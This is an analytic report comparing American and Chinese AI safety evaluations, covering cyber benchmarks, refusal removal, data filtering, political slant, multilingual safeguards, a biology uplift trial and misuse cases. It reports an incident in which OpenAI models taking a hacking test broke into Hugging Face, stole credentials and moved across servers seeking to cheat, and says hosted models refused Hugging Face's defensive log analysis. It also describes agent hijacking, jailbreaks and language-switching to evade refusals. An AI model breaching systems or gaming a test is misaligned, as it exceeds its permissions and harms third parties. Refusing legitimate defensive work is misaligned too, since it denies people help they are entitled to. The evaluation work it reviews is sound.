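A model that is 300 points behind is six months behind if the frontier gains 50 points a month, but ten months behind if the frontier gains 30. A country can therefore appear to catch up while falling further behind in ability. If the gap grows from 300 to 400 points while the frontier speeds up from 50 to 80 points a month, the lag falls from six months to five, even though the odds ratio on any given task grows from about 5.6 to 10.

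CAISI's figures allow a rough estimate of how fast the American frontier advanced. If GPT-5 scored about 800, as V4 did, the frontier rose by 460 points in eight months, or about 58 points a month. At that rate, the 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals only about half a month of progress, so sampling error cannot explain the difference between four months and eight.

The choice of reference model could explain why estimates of the lag differ. V4 was 460 points behind GPT-5.5, or about eight months at 58 points a month, but only 199 points behind Opus 4.6, or about three and a half months. An analyst who compares Chinese models with a typical leading American model will report a much shorter lag than one who always uses the best American model.

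The choice of tasks could also explain it. In an invented example, a Chinese model matches the frontier in two fields out of five and trails by 500 points in the other three. If the five fields count equally, the average gap is 300 points, or six months at 50 points a month. If another tester gives the three weak fields a combined weight of 40 per cent, the gap falls to 200 points and the lag to four months. Item response theory does not take a simple average, but changing the mix of tasks affects its result in much the same way.

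The estimates also cover different models and dates. CAISI's estimate came from DeepSeek V4 in April, while the July reports on UK AISI's work featured GLM-5.2. Both institutes may well be right about what they measured. A regulator preparing banks for cyberattacks should use the cyber estimate and be wary of any general figure that combines hacking with olympiad mathematics.

Some comparisons measure user preference rather than lag. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) cites Stanford University's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in the Arena ratings in March 2026. Arena asks people which of two answers they prefer, so two models can have similar ratings but differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

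### Chinese tests of American and Chinese models

The most detailed Chinese tests come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its first risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), sorted models into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, and none reached the yellow zone for cyberattack. Some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception or for copying themselves to other machines.

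Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report with a harder cyber test called PACEbench, which has 32 simulated environments. In 17 the model attacks one machine with a known flaw, in seven it faces several machines, in five it has to break in by stages, and in three a firewall protects the target. The model passes if any of five attempts finds a hidden piece of text, so a model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on a single attempt has a 67 per cent chance of passing. The scores therefore cannot be compared with CAISI's percentages, although the rankings can.

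| Model | Developer | PACEbench score | Without the firewall tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, US | 0.335 | 0.268 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI, US | 0.280 | 0.213 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba, China | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance, China | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 (open weights) | Z.AI, China | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google, US | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 (open weights) | MiniMax, China | 0.153 | 0.086 |
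| Seed-OSS-36B (open weights) | ByteDance, China | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Kimi-K2-0905 (open weights) | Moonshot, China | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | xAI, US | 0.012 | 0.012 |

The last column is needed because Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their results table lists one success in three for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1. Removing those points doesn't change the order of the models, but it cuts Claude's lead over the best Chinese model from 0.145 to 0.078, so the size of the gap depends heavily on a single task.

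In both the Shanghai and CAISI tests, then, the best American models were the strongest attackers. This agreement is useful because the two laboratories have different incentives. CAISI can present a high American score as evidence of leadership, while a Chinese laboratory can present it as evidence that American models are dangerous. But the Shanghai results do not support a simple national ranking, since Google's model scored below three Chinese models and xAI's came last.

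The results from Liu and colleagues in Shanghai also cannot confirm CAISI's figures for DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3, because their testing ended on 31 January 2026, before either model came out. Both teams tested a Kimi K2 model, but CAISI used the Thinking version and the Shanghai team used an earlier one.

The two laboratories differ more in what they consider a risk. CAISI's evaluation of V4 measured ability in five fields, of which only cybersecurity directly concerns misuse. The Shanghai framework covers seven risks:

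- cyberattack;
- biological and chemical harm;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- deception by the model;
- AI research that escapes human control;
- self-replication;
- collusion between AI systems.

This list is closer to the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which include manipulation and loss of control. The AI Office might therefore learn more from a Shanghai test of persuasion than from anything in CAISI's V4 report. It would still need to check whether the result applied to European users, since Liu and colleagues' persuasion tests in the update had models try to persuade other models. The underlying scores would be more useful to the AI Office than the coloured zones, because the zone boundaries reflect a judgement about acceptable risk.

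According to *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, Concordia AI, the Chinese organisation that wrote the open-weight framework with Z.AI, also runs a platform that monitors models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, for cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. Concordia set it up partly because developers' own assessments follow no common standard and one-off outside tests do not track changes over time. But its open-weight framework leaves out loss of control, on the ground that there is no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse.

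### Which governments use each other's results

The United States and Britain cooperate most closely. NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, lists joint American and British tests of models before their release, dating back to when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute. An international network of such institutes has published shared practices for measuring AI systems. These arrangements help testers produce comparable results, but there appears to be no public agreement that requires the United States, China or the EU to accept another government's findings. British participation in the Kimi K3 test does not bind a British regulator to any decision about the model.

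The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging "views on risks and benefits", according to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same purpose. Neither account mentions test data. The Greek outlet InfoCom noted that the two governments had not specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share through it. CBS News reported that Trump said he was "not looking to open it up" because the United States was ahead.

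On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. The published terms therefore cover testing methods at most.

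For open-weight models, sharing test methods could be almost as useful as sharing data, because both sides already have the model files. If CAISI gave the Shanghai laboratory PortBench and its settings, the laboratory could run the test on DeepSeek V4 and check whether the model scored 44 per cent. CAISI would have good reason to hesitate, since a test becomes less useful once developers can train on its questions, and some cyber tasks could help attackers. The two sides could avoid part of this problem if each ran its own private tests on the same open models from both countries, allowed the same number of attempts, and published only the scores.

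## Experiments on safeguards and languages

Two laboratories can run the same capability test on the same model file, but a safeguard test often measures something outside the file. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) calls the refusals trained into the weights "model-level safeguards" and the filters that remain with the provider "system-level safeguards". Users can weaken model-level safeguards unintentionally. Özcan and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning can damage them and that standard tests often miss the damage.

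CAISI tested the closed American models as the public gets them, with their filters on, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers with no filters added. That is the right comparison for a company choosing between using a hosted American model and running GLM-5.2 itself. But it can't show whether Z.AI is worse at training models to refuse than its American competitors, because the filters may account for part of the gap.

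The wording of a request also affects whether a model refuses it. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used public jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals). It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks with no stated malicious purpose. CAISI treats all these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because its tests used only prompts and left the trained refusals in place.

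### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer can test something closer to the worst case by removing a model's refusals before release and testing what remains. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Training the model to stop refusing brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They also trained versions to do as well as possible at hacking, and at biology with the help of web browsing.

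They compared the results with those of three unmodified open-weight models and o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

| Test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against unmodified open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
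| Finding errors in published protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | Worse | Significantly better |
| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio | Similar on average | 3 to 5 points better than R1-0528 with browsing |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Worse | Not compared |

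The extra hacking training, on 264 challenges, made little difference. The gain on professional exercises was within the margin of error, and no model, including o3, completed any of the simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures came from poor time management and clumsy use of tools. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk discovery on a live network.

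The comparison with other open models is the relevant one for marginal risk, because attackers could already download those models. It probably overstates what gpt-oss added, since only gpt-oss received the extra training and an attacker could have improved the other models too. When Wallace and colleagues tested the released model without browsing, another open model already scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests. They concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

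The comparison with o3 is about absolute risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the modified model did not reach High in either field. But o3 was available only through OpenAI's services, where the company could watch for misuse, so gpt-oss's lower scores don't show that an unmonitored copy adds no risk.

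A regulator in Paris or Beijing could use most of this evidence, but would still have to decide whether OpenAI's High level is the right threshold for its own purposes. It would also be relying largely on a company's tests of its own product, with SecureBio as the main outside check. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and someone using 2026 methods might elicit more capability from the same weights.

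Some developers do not publish this kind of test. According to CAISI, Z.AI reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, hijacking or safeguards, although it co-wrote a framework under which developers should test for the greatest capability anyone could draw out of a model. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that the French company Mistral had published a framework for filtering inputs but no further capability testing. They also criticised Meta for releasing its most advanced open models without publishing an assessment of them against its own safety framework. Any of these companies may have run tests it did not publish. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the public may never see the assessments it sends to the AI Office.

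CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 without the trained refusals. Officials therefore know less about the worst case for GLM-5.2 than for the weaker gpt-oss, even though CAISI thinks GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

### Filtering hazardous material from training data

If a model never learned the dangerous facts, removing its refusals should reveal much less. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, some with all the data and others with a filtered version.

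Their filter first searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. More than 90 per cent of documents contained fewer than two such terms and passed through. The strictest version of the filter removed all the rest. A less strict version, which they used for the final stage of training, sent the flagged documents to a small classifier model and kept those it classified as harmless. This version removed about 5 per cent of that stage's documents instead of 9. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

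To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used the biology questions from WMDP. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing should score 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and ran a harder version in which the model never sees the choices side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

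O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant biology papers. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas the protections developers usually add after the main training tend to fail within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text undid the added protections they tested but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The Wikipedia result may be more useful to a European company that adapts a downloaded model for its own business, since the company does not want to remove the safeguards and might not notice that it had.

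Three hundred million tokens is only about one part in 1,800 of the models' training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run a few hundred steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be harder to get, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce.

A more basic limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody puts documents containing it in the prompt or connects the model to a search engine. Another safeguard made the models worse at using such documents, but nothing that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. If the documents are easy to find, though, the attacker could read them directly, so the model adds less. Filtering seems to work for precise facts but not for general tendencies, since earlier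 experiments that filtered toxic text did not reliably produce better-behaved models. The models that O'Brien and colleagues tested were also small, far weaker than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and were tested on multiple-choice questions.

Knowing that a developer filtered its training data isn't very informative without the details. OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss and o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without that cut, had similar biology scores once both had stopped refusing. Halving the data presumably leaves a model plenty to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly everything their filter flagged.

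A gap in a model's knowledge is part of the model file, unlike a hosted filter, so a laboratory in any country can check for it. The laboratory should check in more than one language, because a filter based on a list of English terms would miss a Chinese paper that contains the same facts. O'Brien and colleagues mention the many languages of web text among the known obstacles to filtering. A model trained heavily on Chinese science might appear to lack the knowledge when tested in English but still have it.

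### DeepSeek and American models compared

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results on safeguards:

- agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions;
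- with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models;
- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The agent result concerns hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that the agent will read. CAISI warns that the agent may then hand over the user's data or run malicious code. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. Any government would count this as a risk, since a hijacked agent in a Shanghai bank would expose Chinese customers. A Chinese regulator could take the finding seriously while ignoring the US commerce secretary's claim that the report is proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

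The regulator would still need the underlying failure rates, because twelve times 0.5 per cent is 6 per cent, while twelve times 5 per cent is 60 per cent. A bank might manage a 6 per cent failure rate with human checks on payments, but nobody should deploy an agent that fails 60 per cent of the time.

The DeepSeek result also does not hold for Chinese models in general. In July 2026, CAISI tried 31 public hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and selected the strongest for each scenario, and none succeeded. When it used an automated system to devise attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 withstood them longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. If an agency had banned all Chinese models from agent work because of the DeepSeek test, it would have excluded one that resists hijacking fairly well.

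The figures for malicious requests are harder to apply in other countries, because governments define harm differently. Most would object to a model helping with malware or weapons, but China's 2023 measures also prohibit content that incites subversion, which an American tester would probably not include. A foreign official would therefore want to see the requests themselves. The gap of 94 to 8 is highly relevant to a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public. It is much less relevant to an estimate of what a skilled attacker could do with a private copy, since that attacker can remove the refusals.

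### Political answers

National values matter most in the third result. Whether a statement about history is false is a factual question, but American officials chose which falsehoods to look for. CAISI recorded as defects some behavior that a Chinese regulator would call compliance with the content rules. A European official might accept every number in the test and still be unsure how to respond, since the EU's list of systemic risks covers harmful manipulation but not political slant as such.

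These results also change with the language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a smaller gap for DeepSeek V3.1, of 12 per cent in Chinese and 5 per cent in English. (CAISI expanded its set of questions between the two tests, so the figures for the two models are not directly comparable.)

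Answers to sensitive questions can change from one version of a model to the next. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) found that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52 per cent of sensitive questions in Chinese, while R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, did so for only 30 per cent. The later R1-0528 gave more stock replies that read like official statements, in English as well as Chinese.

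The slant also appears in answers about other countries. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes an experiment with questions about those countries' human rights, opposition parties and minorities. Kimi switched to Chinese official messages in about a third of its answers on sensitive topics, and DeepSeek in about a quarter. The share of answers with significant official framing was 24 per cent in English and more than doubled when the researchers changed the language. The slant can therefore affect a Slovak or Kenyan ministry even if its users never ask about Tiananmen.

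*Controlling information in the age of AI* provides contrary evidence on language. It gave three Chinese chatbots more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics and found almost the same refusals and official answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin. This result may differ from the other evidence because of the questions, the scoring or the deployment. A chatbot's provider can apply the same filter in every language, while the trained slant in the weights may be strongest in Chinese. If so, testing the app is not a good guide to how the weights behave, and vice versa.

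### Safeguards outside English

A model's refusals can weaken when the language changes. *All Languages Matter* (2023) tested four models then in wide use, two closed and two open, and found all of them much less safe in other languages than in English. The models were least safe in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese. A carefully worded instruction in the prompt reduced the share of unsafe answers in Russian from 13 to 2.7 per cent. A company that hosts a model can add such an instruction to every request, but people who run the weights themselves can leave it out.

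*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found that the gap persists in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, tested in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The gap was smaller than in 2023 tests of GPT-4, which the paper attributes to two more years of multilingual safety training. That is plausible, but the models come from different companies, and other differences between them could also explain the result. The test used 75 requests per language, after dropping 25 about copyright from the original 100. If the true rate of unsafe answers were 10 per cent, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way.

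Llama reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it could not write fluent Yoruba. Counting this failure as a refusal would have made the model look safer in Yoruba than in English, so the copyright requests were dropped.

Governments have run the largest effort to measure these differences. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began with a pilot on one model, led by the American, British and Singaporean institutes. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes its next exercise, which tested two open-weight models in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The institutes wrote 6,000 new translated prompts covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. They also ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity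 prompts and 40 tasks in which the model acted as an agent.

Korea AISI identifies the two models as Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B, so the exercise covered a French and an American model but no Chinese one. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) says that Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise and that Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. It lists neither the United States nor China. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, cites the exercise when discussing evidence that safety training can degrade outside English, particularly in languages with little training data and in prompts that mix languages.

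Korea AISI draws more cautious lessons about method, noting that grading is subjective, translations are imperfect and automatic scoring has limits. These problems can create an apparent difference between languages where none exists. In an invented example, a model gives unsafe answers 2 per cent of the time in both English and French, and the automatic grader catches all of them. If the grader also wrongly flags 1 per cent of safe English answers and 5 per cent of safe French ones, the measured rates will be about 3 per cent for English and 7 per cent for French. The network tried to address these problems in its later test of agents, described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). Native speakers checked the translations into eight languages, two models graded the answers, and people checked the grading.

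### When an English-only test is enough

An English-only test can be enough to reject a safeguard. If a model gives dangerous help in English, it will also give it to someone in Lyon or Shanghai who writes in English or uses a translation tool. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the safeguard works, because the people it is meant to stop can switch to another language.

Ordinary users mostly write in their own language, so the relevant failure rate for them is an average weighted by local language use, like the average over age groups in Pearl and Bareinboim's example. For someone deliberately looking for a weak point, the relevant rate is the highest in any language the model can use well. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hosted model fails on 2 per cent of harmful requests in English, 4 per cent in French and 10 per cent in Swahili. If French users write nine tenths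 of their requests in French and the rest in English, their rate is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 = 3.8 per cent, nearly double the English figure. An attacker in France or anywhere else can use Swahili, where the rate is 10 per cent. A French regulator concerned with ordinary users can therefore commission a test in French, but one concerned with attackers needs tests in many languages. If the attackers have the weights, the regulator would do better to assume that the refusals are gone and look for a worst-case study like OpenAI's.

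For political slant, even the direction of the error is unpredictable. English results for Kimi K2 Thinking understate the slant a Chinese-speaking user in Madrid would see and overstate the slant a Spanish-speaking user would see. A Spanish agency would have to test the model in both languages and repeat the tests when Moonshot publishes a new version.

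## Trials with people and records of misuse

OpenAI's worst-case study measured what a model could do once its refusals were gone, but not whether a person could use the model's help to finish a dangerous task. That question matters most in biology, where somebody has to handle the cells and liquids. Researchers can investigate it by giving volunteers a harmless version of the task, or by examining what criminals and spies have already done with models.

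### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked in an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without the safety classifiers that providers use to block dangerous requests.

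The main test had three parts: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Together these resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus in the trial was a harmless one that laboratories use to carry genes. Participants got a goal but no instructions, so they had to work out a method and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

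Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed all three parts, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the model group succeeded against 55.3 per cent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Models were less useful for assembling DNA, because they often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows hand technique better than text.

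### How large an effect the trial could have missed

The main comparison includes only nine successes. The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6 per cent, the rate with models could be from under 2 per cent to about 17 per cent. In percentage points, the same counts are consistent with models lowering success by about 10 points or raising it by about 7. A government with a limit of 5 points, as in the invented example of countries A and B, could not tell from this result whether the models exceeded it.

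Hong and colleagues expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the model group to finish, far more than did. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would mean a rise in the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. Raising that chance to 80 per cent would require more than 300 people in each group.

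The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial (the other two were measuring liquids accurately and measuring RNA) and allowed for differences in skill between participants. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model is right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lies in that range, and about an 86 per cent probability that it is above 1. (The upper end matches that of the other interval by coincidence.) A modest benefit is therefore likely, but there may be no benefit, and a fivefold increase is very unlikely.

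This estimate is less reliable than the main result because the researchers added the analysis after the trial. It also describes a single typical task, whereas someone building a virus has to complete several. For the three-part sequence, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Completion rates may also understate how much help people received. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and the model group was ahead at 21 of them. Someone who gets further in eight weeks might succeed with more time, and an attacker could take longer than that.

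The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Companies that sell models would presumably welcome a finding of little uplift. However, the researchers registered their main outcome in advance and did not tell the assessors which group each participant was in, so a funder would have had little opportunity to influence the result.

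### What a Chinese or European regulator could take from it

Pearl and Bareinboim's formula requires an effect for every relevant group. This trial supplies one only for novices, because the researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. A regulator worried about trained biologists would need another source for the effect on them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the effect on growing cells, but 84 per cent of participants scored in the bottom third of the experience scale, so the comparison was mostly between beginners.

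The participants may not be representative even of novices. Four fifths were undergraduates, half came from biology-related fields, and all lived around Boston. A regulator in France could reasonably assume that French science students would respond in much the same way, but that assumption would be harder to defend for people who left school at sixteen.

The trial also gave participants equipment, materials and a workspace, which a real attacker would have to obtain, so the result applies to someone who already has a laboratory. The trial didn't test whether a model would help an attacker buy reagents without attracting attention, or how much local suppliers' checks would slow the attacker down.

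Language affects both groups, since all participants needed good English and searched an internet with plenty of English-language material. Mainland China blocks Google and YouTube, so an internet group in Shanghai would rely on other search engines and video sites. If those were less helpful, people without the model would do worse, and the same model would provide more uplift. If Chinese sites had equally good laboratory videos, the uplift might be similar. Uplift can therefore differ between countries even when the model and its answers stay the same.

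The participants used closed models from mid-2025, but the result is somewhat relevant to open weights. CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 performed much like GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks of the trial. A model without classifiers is also more like a private copy than like the public service. The trial is therefore a rough guide to how much V4 might help novices, provided V4 gives equally good laboratory advice, which CAISI did not test. It is a poor guide to stronger models. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because specialised biology tools have improved and users may learn to get more out of a model. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a dish of cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

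Repeating the trial with local participants would settle more about these differences than further argument would. Hong and colleagues found that earlier public studies mostly tested written planning, and that the few with real laboratory work were very small or short. Open weights would make a repeat easier to interpret. Laboratories in Lyon and Shanghai could give participants the same model file, so any difference in uplift would have to come from the people, the language or the surroundings. Providers change hosted models over time, as happened in this trial when GPT-5 arrived partway through.

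### What closed providers can see

Trials use volunteers who have no wish to harm anyone, but providers of hosted models can observe people who do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company discovered after noticing suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking in and stealing data. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

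Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and to rewrite it until the products no longer did. The spies, whose methods matched those of the hacking group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

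Other cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. In one intrusion they stole a victim's access keys for AI services, then used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In another they broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

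These cases show that keeping weights closed does not prevent serious misuse. The evidence also transfers well in one respect, because a European official can use an American company's account of an attack on a European ministry, without adjusting it, to decide which systems to protect.

The cases are much less useful for estimating how common misuse is. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they "aren't typical misuse". It can describe only the people it caught, and it has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works. A separate Anthropic analysis draws on a much larger sample, 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but it also covers only people who were caught.

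The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) lists China, Russia, Iran and Yemen among the countries connected with the 2026 cases. The list depends on who chose Claude, whom Anthropic detected and which cases it published, so a regulator could not use it as the mix of attackers in Pearl and Bareinboim's formula.

An AP article carried by WDBO reports that Anthropic blocked research that could have led to biological weapons. Unlike a trial with volunteers, this is evidence that people seek such help from AI models, but it does not show whether they would have succeeded or how much the model would have contributed.

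### Missing records for open weights

A victim often cannot tell which model an attacker used. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and moved between several groups of servers over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions but did not know whether they came from a hosted model or an open-weight one.

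OpenAI's security team had noticed unusual activity internally, and the company then confirmed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The models had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and were looking for information that would let them cheat. OpenAI could identify them because they were running on its systems. If somebody had launched the same attack with a downloaded model, the model's developer would have had no logs to check, and the model might still be listed as unknown in the public record.

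This difference makes counts of published cases misleading. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 20 serious attacks use closed models and 20 use open ones. If each closed-model attack has a 40 per cent chance of leading to a public report that identifies the model, the public will hear of about eight. If the chance for each open-model attack is 2 per cent, the probability that the public will hear of none is 67 per cent. An official who compared eight cases with none might conclude that open models were safer, though attackers had used both equally often.

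Investigators can still discover misuse of open models. They may find weights on a seized computer, or malware that contains the address of the model it calls. Cloud companies that host open models can also keep logs. Outsiders sometimes learn about a use that the developer could not observe, as in the allegation about Chinese military use of Llama. Such discoveries depend on luck and on which agencies are looking, so a short list of cases is only weak evidence that open models are safe.

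Tse and colleagues suggest that developers infer how people might misuse open models from the abuse of comparable hosted systems, watch the modified versions that people publish, and share warnings with other companies. Anthropic's cases could inform such inferences, since the software that coordinates AI agents in an attack can often run with a different model. The inference is weakest for careful attackers, who have the most reason to avoid hosted services and so may be missing from the hosted record. Tools for tracing harmful models to their origin could eventually help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists such methods among the research needs, but Tse and colleagues note that the identifying marks developers put in a model are harder to preserve once its weights are public.

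### A Chinese model in Hugging Face's defence

Hugging Face also used AI to read the attacker's log, reconstruct the order of events and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. The log was full of real attack commands, and when the company sent it to leading hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face then ran Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so neither the stolen credentials nor the attacker's data had to leave its systems. The analysis took hours, and the company says it would usually take days.

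Hugging Face did not name the hosted models in its first account. Fortune (2026) reports that a later account identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had refused a large part of the work. OpenAI supports part of the story, since its staff found Hugging Face already using open models for the investigation when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face is the only source for the claim about refusals, and it has a business interest in open models. Still, the claim is plausible because an investigator and an attacker may both ask a model to explain the same malicious code.

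The investigation is one well-documented example of the defensive benefit that the signatories of Microsoft's open letter claimed. To judge how much GLM-5.2 added, an analyst would ask what the company would have used without it, which is the marginal-risk test in reverse. An older open model might have done the job more slowly. A hosted provider could also have given verified investigators a less restricted version, if it had set up such access beforehand. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to test, before an emergency, a model they can run themselves.

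That advice applies in any country where a company has suitable hardware and may lawfully use the model. A French bank could follow it with GLM-5.2. If the US government adopted the ban proposed by the House chairmen, a federal agency could not use GLM-5.2 but could prepare an American open model instead.

### Marginal risk against the record

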